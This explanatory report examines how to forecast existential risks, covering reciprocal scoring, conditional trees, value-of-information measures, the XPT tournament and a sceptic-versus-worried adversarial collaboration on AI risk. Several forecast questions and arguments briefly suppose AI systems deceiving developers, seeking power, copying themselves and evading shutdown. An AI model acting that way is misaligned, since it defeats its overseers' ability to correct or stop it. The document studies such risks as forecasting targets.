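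The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. In the Brier scoring group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners. The next table gives median errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, where lower is better. The control medians are below zero because a few very poor forecasters raised that group's average error.

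| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error of all five values | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On central forecasts, reciprocal and ordinary scoring produced almost the same accuracy (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. On averages, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse, improving on the control group by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for ordinary scoring. That difference is within the margin of error, so reciprocal scoring may deliver the whole benefit of ordinary scoring or only about two-thirds of it.

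Ordinary scoring did significantly better on all five values together (p = 0.03), but this result means little because the measure favours ranges that are too narrow. The researchers added up the squared distance of each value from the outcome, and anyone can minimise that total by entering nearly the same number five times. Judging by the median answers, the ordinary-scoring group gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well either kind of reward works at the ends of the range, where rare disasters would lie.

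It also tested an easy version of the method. According to the paper, the superforecasters were competing to predict the actual outcomes, although the reciprocal group was told that the panel would be scored on agreement with one another. Participants were therefore trying to match forecasts that depended on real outcomes. For a question about 2100, the other team would have no outcome to be scored against. Astral Codex Ten wrote in its discussion of the XPT that past experiments had validated reciprocal scoring, but those experiments covered forecasts made a few weeks ahead.

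In the second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records tried to predict each other's estimates. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Their forecasts that assumed no new policies can be compared with what happened. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but that year's toll had reached nearly 317,000 by 29 September. Forecasters had typically given only a 5% chance that it would exceed 300,000 by the end of the year. The study had no group with ordinary rewards, and such a group might have done no better. But two skilled teams working separately had agreed closely about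 policies while badly underestimating deaths.

### Why the best predictors of others gave lower risks in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT participants best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For extinction from AI, the gap among superforecasters was more than fourfold.

This may be a reason to trust the lower estimates. Predicting the views of people who disagree requires understanding their arguments, which should also help with forecasting. A 2022 paper by Karger and colleagues cites work by Atanasov and Mark Himmelstein that found such measures useful for spotting talented forecasters.

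But the same pattern could appear even if the best predictors knew nothing more about the risk. Suppose everyone assumes that others share their view, and the group's median is 0.4%. Someone who believes 0.1% then misses the median by 0.3 percentage points, while someone who believes 10% misses it by 9.6. The second miss is also larger as a ratio (25-fold against fourfold). The low forecaster looks more perceptive because her estimate happens to be closer to the group's median. If the median were 20%, the person who believes 10% would look more perceptive.

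The 2025 journal paper on the XPT supports this explanation for AI. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were strongly worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This is evidence that these participants misjudged the others' views, and perhaps that they had not fully taken in the opposing arguments, but it doesn't show whether they also misjudged the risk from AI.

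The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risk. If predicting others well were a strong sign of accuracy, the more accurate participants should also have tended to give lower risks, as the best predictors of others did. An adviser who lowered her estimates because those predictors gave low ones would be relying on a measure that nobody has validated over decades.

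### Ways the method can fail

Reciprocal scoring cannot correct an error that both teams share. In 2022 Karger and colleagues accepted that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They would treat such scores as credible only where the scores help to reduce noise or bias, or to predict observable events. The XPT's superforecasters, for example, gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in 2025. If the organisers had scored that question reciprocally against the superforecasters, a participant who privately thought the chance was 50% would have earned most by answering 2.3%. She would have been rewarded in 2022, three years before the result showed that the superforecasters' answer was a poor target.

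Forecasters may also rely on a stereotype of the other team instead of doing research. For example, a participant might assume that specialists on China are obsessed with biological war and copy the answer she expects from them. The proposed safeguard is to use superforecasters, because their records give little reason to expect bias and their opinions on a new subject are hard to guess. An anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament offers a partial test of whether forecasters report what they believe. Of the 19 forecasters who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

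When asked why they had departed from their beliefs, four of the 19 said they had thought the other group might be biased. Five believed they could spot patterns in how forecasters would respond, and seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other's, even if it was inaccurate. Good recruitment seems to have kept the problem small but not eliminated it. The problem would probably be worse on existential risk, where many participants belong to well-known camps. In the XPT, knowing the reputations of experts and superforecasters could directly improve a participant's score.

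One variant uses these known positions. Peter Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters could predict each school's forecasts. Karger and colleagues point out that this gives less experienced forecasters a structure and makes mistakes easier to trace, but creates extra work for very skilled forecasters. The approach could also reward forecasters for understanding an argument without requiring them to adopt it.

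Reciprocal scoring also discourages the use of private information, since a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. This is a problem because specialists are often consulted for knowledge that few others have. The proposed remedy is large teams whose members share what they find. If each person on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A team of a dozen, as in the COVID-19 tournament, will miss it 28% of the time, and three of the 19 survey respondents said they had thought they might have information the other team lacked. Larger teams also don't help when the information is secret. A virologist may know of an unpublished result, or an official may know of a classified nuclear near miss, and neither can safely tell 50 colleagues.

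Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers. The authors suggest preventing this by keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring discussions, and scoring forecasters against several teams or against individuals drawn at random. The 2021 studies did not test these measures. Superforecasters who have worked together before may recognise one another's habits even without names.

Organisers can discourage laziness by recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions and holding contests for the best written explanations. Even without these measures, the reciprocal group in the 2021 experiment spent slightly longer on the survey than the ordinary-scoring group and consulted about as many sources, though neither difference was significant. This is encouraging, but participants needed only about four minutes per question, far less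 than the XPT demanded. One XPT participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled losing motivation as everything took longer than expected, and thought that others had often written their notes hastily. A single recollection is weak evidence, but it concerns the kind of long, difficult task on which people would be most tempted to stop early.

The payment formula can add to that temptation. Karger and colleagues propose prizes that depend on the squared distance from the other team's median. If that median is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% has a squared error of 0.000081. A miss of ten percentage points on an ordinary question gives a squared error of 0.01, over 120 times as large. A forecaster with limited time would therefore do best to neglect the extinction questions. Organisers could fix this by measuring distance as a ratio, so that a tenfold miss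 reduces the prize by the same amount at every level of risk.

### Whether quick feedback helps with distant events

In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues expect reciprocal scoring to be most useful for distant events, because people who will soon receive a score should feel more accountable and pay more attention to data. To illustrate this, they suppose that accuracy after n years is the starting accuracy multiplied by d to the power √n, and they assume that d is 0.75 with ordinary scoring and 0.9 with reciprocal scoring. After 25 years, forecasters would retain 24% of their starting accuracy with ordinary scoring and 59% with reciprocal scoring. The assumed value of 0.9 may be optimistic, because feedback within days can teach a forecaster what the other team thinks about 2050 but not whether that team is right.

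The paper proposes a way to find out, called shadowing. Organisers would pair every question that will take years to resolve with a reciprocal version that they can score almost at once. As outcomes arrive, they could measure how quickly the early scores become less useful. The XPT has already collected much of the material for such a test, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it is examining predictions of others' views as an early indicator of reliable long-range forecasts. Once the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can check whether the people who best predicted their colleagues' views in 2022 were also better at predicting events.

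## Which short-run events would tell us most about long-run risk?

Reciprocal scoring can quickly show forecasters how well they know one another's views, but they have to watch events to learn whether the world is becoming more dangerous. Karger and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the events anyone can check soon often have little bearing on risk by 2100. Their paper proposes using conditional trees and clusters of early warning signs to ease this trade-off between rigour and relevance.

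Economists have a similar problem when they study childhood programmes whose benefits appear decades later. Karger and colleagues cite research by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and others that used short-run measures correlated with adult outcomes to estimate the long-run effects. Those economists had data on people who had already grown up. Nobody has comparable data on which civilisations died out and which survived, so any link between a short-run event and extinction depends on judgement.

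### Clusters of early warning signs

A cluster is a set of short-run questions that are each relevant to the same distant outcome. The 2022 paper's example is a scenario in which rapid advances in AI severely disrupt white-collar employment by about 2040. In 2015, experts nominated three early signs of this scenario, trying to choose events that correlated strongly with it but weakly with one another.

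Signs that usually appear together add little information beyond the first. Suppose an analyst gives a scenario a 10% chance, and each of three signs is three times as likely to appear if the scenario is going to happen as if it isn't. If the signs are otherwise independent, seeing all three multiplies the odds by 27 and raises her estimate to 75%. If they always appear together, the second and third add nothing, and her estimate should rise only to 25%.

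Clusters are easy to build because nobody has to specify the order of events. But experts rely on hunches to choose the signs, and Karger and colleagues admit they have no objective way to check those choices. Conditional trees take more work because their builders must state how each event would change the probability of the next.

### Working through a tree

The 2022 paper illustrates the idea with invented probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070. The tree splits first on whether AI scores above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a collection of programming problems. It then splits on whether the world economy grows by more than 15% a year by 2045, several times the usual rate.

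| AI programming skill by 2030 | Growth above 15% by 2045 | Chance of this path | Chance of catastrophe on this path | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (50%) | Yes (45%) | 22.5% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Strong (50%) | No (55%) | 27.5% | 8% | 2.2% |
| Weak (50%) | Yes (10%) | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Weak (50%) | No (90%) | 45% | 1% | 0.45% |

By the law of total probability, the overall risk is the sum of the last column, 7.4%. If AI turns out to be strong at programming, the risk is 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4%. If not, it is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%. A forecaster who accepts these numbers should therefore expect her estimate to rise or fall by six percentage points in 2030.

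The paper contrasts this with a tree whose first question is whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series. Whatever the result, the chance of very fast growth is 15%, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% with such growth and 8% without it. The total risk of catastrophe is 9.05% whether the team wins or loses, so learning the result would not change a forecaster's estimate.

The two trees also give different totals for the same catastrophe, 7.4% and 9.05%. This doesn't matter in an illustration, but a real forecaster's total should be the same whichever events she uses to break it down. Forecasters can therefore check their consistency by building two trees for the same risk.

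### The evidence ratio

To compare questions before any of them resolve, Karger and colleagues would ask a panel of superforecasters for the probability of the final outcome on each side of a split. They then calculate

Evidence ratio = |mean forecast if the event happens − mean forecast if it does not| ÷ (ε + average of the two standard deviations)

The standard deviations measure how much panel members disagree given each answer, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero if they all agree. Suppose a panel's mean forecasts match the AI tree's 13.4% and 1.4%, with invented standard deviations of 6 and 2 percentage points. Ignoring ε, the ratio is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. If the standard deviations were 20 and 4 points, the ratio would be only 1, because the panel would still be badly divided after learning the answer. The Red Sox question scores zero because the panel's mean forecast is the same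 whichever way it resolves.

A high ratio requires forecasters to agree about what an event would mean. This makes it a doubtful guide in a field where whole camps disagree, since disagreement lowers the ratio even when an event would rightly alarm half the panel and leave the other half unmoved. The ratio also ignores how likely the event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase fear of nuclear extinction and could have an excellent ratio, but Karger and colleagues put its probability below 1 in 100,000, so a forecaster who watches for it will almost certainly learn nothing. Karger and colleagues tell question writers to look for events that are both informative and reasonably likely, but the formula accounts only for how informative an event would be.

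### The value of information

A later measure, the value of information, includes both. McCaslin and colleagues used it in their 2024 study of conditional trees. Let p be a person's current estimate of the final risk, q the chance that the short-run event happens, and p₁ and p₀ her estimates of the final risk after learning that it did or did not. Then

Value of information = q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p)

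where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

D is the average penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule for reporting b when a is correct. The value of information is therefore the improvement a forecaster expects in her log score from learning the answer. The study divides this by its largest possible value, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the improvement she would expect from learning whether the final outcome will occur. The result is the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove.

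The measure shows why a question about a shocking event can be a poor one. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction through nuclear war a 0.1% chance and would raise this to 10% after a nuclear attack on Tokyo. If the attack has a 1-in-100,000 chance, asking about it would remove about 0.05% of her uncertainty. Suppose she also gives deadly naval skirmishes in the South China Sea a 5% chance and would raise her extinction estimate only to 0.15% if they occurred. Asking about the skirmishes would remove about 0.07% of her uncertainty, slightly more than asking about the nuclear attack.

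Even a good question can leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The risk is 13.4% on one side of the first split in the AI tree and 1.4% on the other, but learning which side applies would remove only about 11% of the uncertainty, because a forecaster would still not know whether the catastrophe was coming.

### Interviews about AI risk

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than those on forecasting websites. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The institute's funders and contacts recommended the experts, 13 of whom put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%.

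Each interviewee first estimated the long-run risk. The interviewer then asked for an event, at least 10% likely, that would substantially change that estimate, and usually for further events at two later dates. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000. Because some interviewees expected AI to advance too quickly for the planned dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070 to be useful, the researchers began letting people choose their own.

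The interviews produced 75 questions, which the institute's staff rewrote so that most had clear criteria. This sometimes changed an idea considerably. One expert's proposed warning sign was AI shutting many people out of some important part of life and doing significant harm, with an inadequate response. The final question has no criterion for the response, and it resolves positively if, for example, AI systems in one country keep at least 1% of the population from a non-trivial part of their money for a year. The researchers note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. An overly strict automated fraud detector might therefore come close to triggering a question meant to detect the loss of human control.

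Eight superforecasters then judged all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. Five of the researchers' colleagues, standing in for worried experts, also ranked the questions. The researchers used these results to choose a shorter list, which the superforecasters and 11 real experts rated carefully. The stand-ins were poor substitutes for the experts, whose second favourite among the questions due by 2030 was one the researchers had drawn at random from those ranked in the bottom half. The discarded questions may well include others that the experts would have valued.

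### Which questions scored best

The superforecasters who rated the questions gave extinction from AI an average probability of 0.25%, and the experts gave it 16.8%. For each group, the table shows the average probability of the event and the average share of uncertainty that the question would remove.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: probability | Experts: uncertainty removed |
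|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is inadequate | 2050 | 6% | 6.3% | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 37% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.7% | 17% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 54% | 3.0% |
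| Experts judge a cheap extinction-level pathogen feasible | 2030 | 39% | 1.4% | 25% | 0.2% |
| A leading laboratory's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 1.0% | 66% | 0.9% |
| AI spending is high, but safety is difficult and neglected | 2070 | 38% | 0.5% | 19% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and demonstrably safe | 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 46% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters learned most from questions about visible harm. Experts also found some of those questions useful, but learned more from questions about whether developers can make advanced AI do what people intend. These rankings are uncertain because only four to eight people rated each question, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

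One person's forecasts could determine a question's rank. One superforecaster thought there was only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of things like money and voting by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. By the formula above, the question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty. Without these forecasts, the average for the other seven people would be about 0.5% instead of 3.6%, and the question would no longer top the 2030 list.

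The experts' results show that questions with early deadlines can be much less informative. Questions due by 2030 removed 0.63% of the experts' uncertainty on average, against 5.9% for those with later deadlines, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.043). For superforecasters, the figures were 1.2% and 1.5%, which is no clear difference. For people who already think AI very dangerous, even carefully chosen events before 2030 would settle little. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had a similar result. Its best short-run question would on average close only about one point of a 25-point gap, according to Rodriguez and Harris's published interview with Karger.

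The same event can also move two groups' risk estimates in opposite directions. If no AI system by 2070 is both generally capable and demonstrably safe, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction risk by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took the event as a sign that nobody had built generally capable AI. Asking first whether such AI exists and then whether it is safe would have removed this ambiguity.

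### Comparison with public forecasting sites

McCaslin and colleagues used superforecasters' ratings to compare 13 of the questions from their interviews with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every question from the sites. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = 0.025). Among questions due later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

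The comparison is biased towards the interview questions. The researchers chose most of their 13 questions from a pool of 75 because they scored well in the first round, where some of the scores came from the same eight superforecasters, but chose the sites' questions for popularity. People often forecast on a popular question because they care about the event itself, such as whether AI will make a good film, rather than its bearing on extinction. Without the unusual answer about people being shut out of money and voting, the interview questions' advantage for 2030 would be roughly sixfold instead of ninefold. Interviews probably produce better questions about extinction, but this study can't show how much better.

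The method also produced questions on subjects that the sites had covered little. Harm caused by AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions, but only 7% of those on the sites' questions. One staff member checked 31 expert suggestions about making AI safe and judged that existing questions fully or mostly covered only two of them.

This process took a lot of work, and the experts were much more eager to suggest questions than to rate them. The researchers recommend shorter interviews that yield one or two questions each, perhaps with help from language models.

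### Whether people update as they say they will

These scores depend on people predicting how they would react to news, which they may do badly. Some forecasters initially gave contradictory answers. For example, someone might give extinction a 1% chance, a warning event a 20% chance, and extinction after that event a 10% chance, even though the last two answers alone imply at least a 2% risk of extinction. The survey software asked people to correct such contradictions, but consistent answers can still be poor predictions of how someone will react.

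A proper test would compare people's predicted updates with what they believe once the outcomes are known. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again as questions resolve, beginning in 2030. The carefully rated questions have deadlines between 2030 and 2070. Most cannot resolve negatively before their deadlines, though a positive answer could come at any time. The question about deceptive AI could resolve especially early, because it resolves positively if a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. The expert who inspired the question had in mind a system that did something bad after release. If a harmless laboratory finding resolved the question instead, forecasters might reasonably refuse to update as they had predicted.

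Seven of the study's superforecasters took a second survey in early 2024, about seven months after the first. Five had not changed their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, but two had raised theirs, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers think that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused the increases. Both estimates roughly quadrupled, a larger change than the group had predicted, on average, for all but two of the 13 interview questions. If opinions can shift this much for reasons that nobody listed in advance, a list of indicators captures only part of what changes people's minds.

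That second survey covered every combination of four high-scoring events: mass exclusion from money, voting and similar rights, a feasible extinction-level pathogen, a million deaths caused by AI, and a power-seeking system. If all four happened, the superforecasters would multiply their average estimate by 10.7, from 0.94% to about 10%, which is still well below the 16.8% that the experts gave without any of these events. The experts would lower their estimate to about 10% if no developer had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050. The two groups' estimates would therefore converge only if each group received strong evidence against its present view, and most of the events that would raise the superforecasters' estimate would also raise the experts'.

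In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues posted the four questions rated most informative on Metaculus, along with forecasts of extinction conditional on each. A larger group of forecasters could show whether the ratings depended on the few people who took part, and a record of their estimates over time would show who updates as their conditional forecasts implied.

### Dangers that no question covers

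A set of indicators can mislead a government if the danger comes by a route they don't cover. Karger and colleagues want a tree to cover all the important routes and still be short enough to use, but these aims conflict. Interviewers in the 2024 study usually followed one plausible route per person. Most of the experts were already worried about AI, so their suggestions may reflect a shared picture of how AI could go wrong. The superforecasters would keep about 30% of their original estimate even if none of the four events in the second survey happened, which suggests they saw a good deal of danger elsewhere.

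Consulting people with different views would reduce this problem. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes how one forecaster can fill in another's tree with her own probabilities. If her total differs, she can see which branch causes the difference. She may also notice a missing branch more easily in someone else's tree than in her own.

An event can also indicate risk without causing it. Very fast economic growth goes with higher risk in the 2022 tree because it suggests that AI has become powerful. A government that held growth down by raising taxes would lose the warning sign without making AI any safer. A tree for choosing policies therefore has to show how an intervention would change the risk, which can differ from what an event would reveal about it.

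### Questions that could help an attacker

Some precursors are dangerous to publish. The leaders of a secret bioweapons programme could use a published list of suspicious purchases to learn which ones to hide. Karger and colleagues say it would be reckless to hold a contest in which experts predict one another's views on which pathogens someone could most efficiently edit to cause the greatest harm. They suggest that intelligence agencies might consider doing such work in secret, if the benefit to defence outweighs the risk of a leak.

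It is harder to decide whether to publish questions that reveal less. The 2024 study published its question about whether experts think someone could make an extinction-level pathogen for under $5 million. The question names no organism or method. If a panel of virologists said yes, governments could learn of a serious threat, but an attacker would also learn that the attempt was worth making. The XPT's organisers were more cautious and kept extinction and catastrophe questions about pathogens out of the main tournament.

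Karger and colleagues reject both unrestricted inquiry and a ban on any research that someone can imagine being misused. They describe two groups that want the same future but disagree about the facts. One group puts the chance that open research will help attackers more than defenders at 1 in 1,000, and the other puts it at 999 in 1,000. Both would change their policy if their estimate crossed 1 in 100, a threshold that makes sense if the loss from a catastrophe is about 99 times the benefit of openness. Karger and colleagues suggest asking each group to predict how the other expects a panel of impartial scientists to judge the danger, in the hope that the groups' factual estimates will converge. They acknowledge that real opponents usually disagree about values as well. Their working rule is to slow research down when leading scientists raise an alarm, as they believed scientists were doing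 about engineered pandemics in 2022, and otherwise to proceed at full speed.

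## Do explanations and debate improve judgements of existential risk?

Karger and colleagues hope that opponents who have to predict one another's views about dangerous research will come to disagree less. Forecasters have since tried a more direct approach, arguing about existential risk for weeks or months with people who disagree with them. To judge whether this helps, we need to ask separately whether a reader finds an explanation convincing, whether she changes her forecast because of it, and whether her new forecast is more accurate. She may admire an essay on nuclear escalation but keep her estimate because she had already allowed for everything in it. She may also change her estimate and make it less accurate.

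### Scoring an explanation by its effect on the reader

In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues score persuasiveness by how much an explanation reduces the reader's squared error:

Persuasiveness = (forecast before reading − outcome)² − (forecast after reading − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a positive score means that the explanation helped.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that two nuclear powers will exchange fire this year, then raises her forecast to 40% after reading a gripping account of how a border incident could escalate. The account can be scored by how much it reduces the squared error of her forecast. If nothing happens, the score is 0.1² − 0.4² = −0.15, because the account persuaded her but made her forecast less accurate. If the two powers do exchange fire, the score is 0.9² − 0.6² = 0.45. A single outcome is therefore a poor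 test of an explanation, just as it is of a forecaster. If such events happen with frequency q, the average score is (0.1 − q)² − (0.4 − q)², which is positive only when q is above 25%, halfway between her two forecasts.

The score also depends on who reads the explanation, because even an excellent one scores zero with a reader who already knew its contents.

The measure fails completely for extinction because survival is the only outcome anyone could score. An author could therefore earn credit only by lowering people's estimates of the risk, however bad the arguments were.

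### Four months of argument in the XPT

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT's organisers designed the tournament's stages to encourage persuasive explanations that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. Superforecasters and experts had four months to produce them, but Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported "minimal convergence of beliefs". At the end, the AI specialists' median probability of extinction from AI was still eight times the superforecasters'.

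Some participants and readers blamed the tournament's format. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, collects several of their complaints. One participant recalled that comments and chat messages dwindled as the tournament went on. Another had not noticed any experts who knew much about machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people underrated AI, because he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people disagreed. A reader suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI, and doubted that they could absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other topics.

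In their 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues suggest that the deadlock may have arisen because participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that strongly worried participants made extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated others' worry. They also argue that ideal Bayesian reasoners who sifted the evidence methodically should have influenced one another, which would make the deadlock puzzling if participants had reasoned that way.

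### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023 to find out whether more intensive discussion would succeed. Such projects require opponents to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The researchers chose 11 sceptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had written good explanations. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other group, they looked for people likely to put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The 11 they recruited were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and several had strong forecasting records. Because the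 researchers picked people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and each had to summarise the other's position. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when online discussions turned combative. The sceptics also received extra reading on the dangers of AI, and most attended three question sessions with specialists. The project therefore tested more thoroughly whether the case for danger could persuade the sceptics than whether the sceptics' case could reassure the worried group.

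The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or yearly world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Estimate | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried group, start | Worried group, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
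| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six gave the public and political response to AI as their reason, rather than anything a sceptic had told them. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just become available, and regulators were beginning to react. One participant halved an estimate of 60%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which is closer to the kind of reason a debate is meant to produce. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

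The project had no comparison group of people who followed the same news without debating, so it cannot show how much the debate itself contributed. Any effect the debate had was small compared with the original disagreement.

The groups also disagreed about disasters that would leave many survivors. The median worried participant put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 32%, while the median sceptic put it at 1%. Doubts about whether an AI system could kill people in even the most remote villages therefore explain only part of the gap.

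### Whether each side understood the other

After the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's account of its opponents' case largely matched the opponents' own. Both groups described the sceptical case in terms of how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone and how little real-world evidence there is. In the case for worry, both mentioned the speed of AI progress, the pressure on developers to be careless, the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

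The match was not complete. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the worried group's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. One worried participant called this way of thinking "default-failure", and the sceptics' way "default-success". The choice between them can greatly change the estimated risk. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 3%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of extinction is 67%. Neither set of assumptions looks absurd by itself, so a person who considers only one may not notice how much it affects their estimate.

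Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that poor engagement did not cause the deadlock "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is fairer, because the researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, three of the 11 worried participants were dissatisfied with the other group, and some people on both sides still thought their opponents had misunderstood them. Repeating an opponent's argument is also easier than seeing why the opponent finds it compelling.

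### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would most change a person's estimate or narrow a disagreement. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes. The participants spent around ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and around an hour on each of four. The next table gives each group's median probability for some of the events in these questions, all with deadlines around 2030, and its median estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if each event happened.

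| Event | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
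| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% |

The first event in the table was the best crux for narrowing the gap. It would have to come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or from a group with similar aims. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every worried participant, and this crux was expected to narrow the gap most for 49 of the 121 pairs.

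Even so, the answer would not narrow the gap much. In the pair with the median result, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the worried participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The sceptic gave the finding a 15% chance and would hardly change their estimate in response to it. The worried participant gave it a 31.5% chance and would move to 30.5% after a positive answer or 19.4% after a negative one. The gap would widen to about 30 points in the first case and narrow to about 19 in the second. Using 22% as a compromise between the pair's probabilities for the finding, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or 5%.

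The groups would thus converge mostly because the absence of bad news would reassure the worried side. Even this small effect depends on the compromise probability. By the worried participant's own figures, the average gap after the answer is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as before. People with consistent beliefs cannot expect the news to raise or lower their own estimate on average, because they would already have adjusted it. The worried participant should therefore expect a smaller gap only if the sceptic's estimate is likely to rise.

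The sceptics face a tighter limit. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. She must therefore consider any very alarming discovery unlikely.

Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate would fall to 6% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not move at all. One sceptic said these researchers had not convinced him so far, so he was not sure he should follow them later. For the median pair on this question, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to widen the disagreement by about 10%. They think most participants were not simply deferring to their friends. If people whose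 reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too.

Several popular topics mattered very little. The groups disagreed sharply about whether the US government would require testing, but neither the answer to that question nor US economic growth of 4% a year would change the median participant's estimate in either group.

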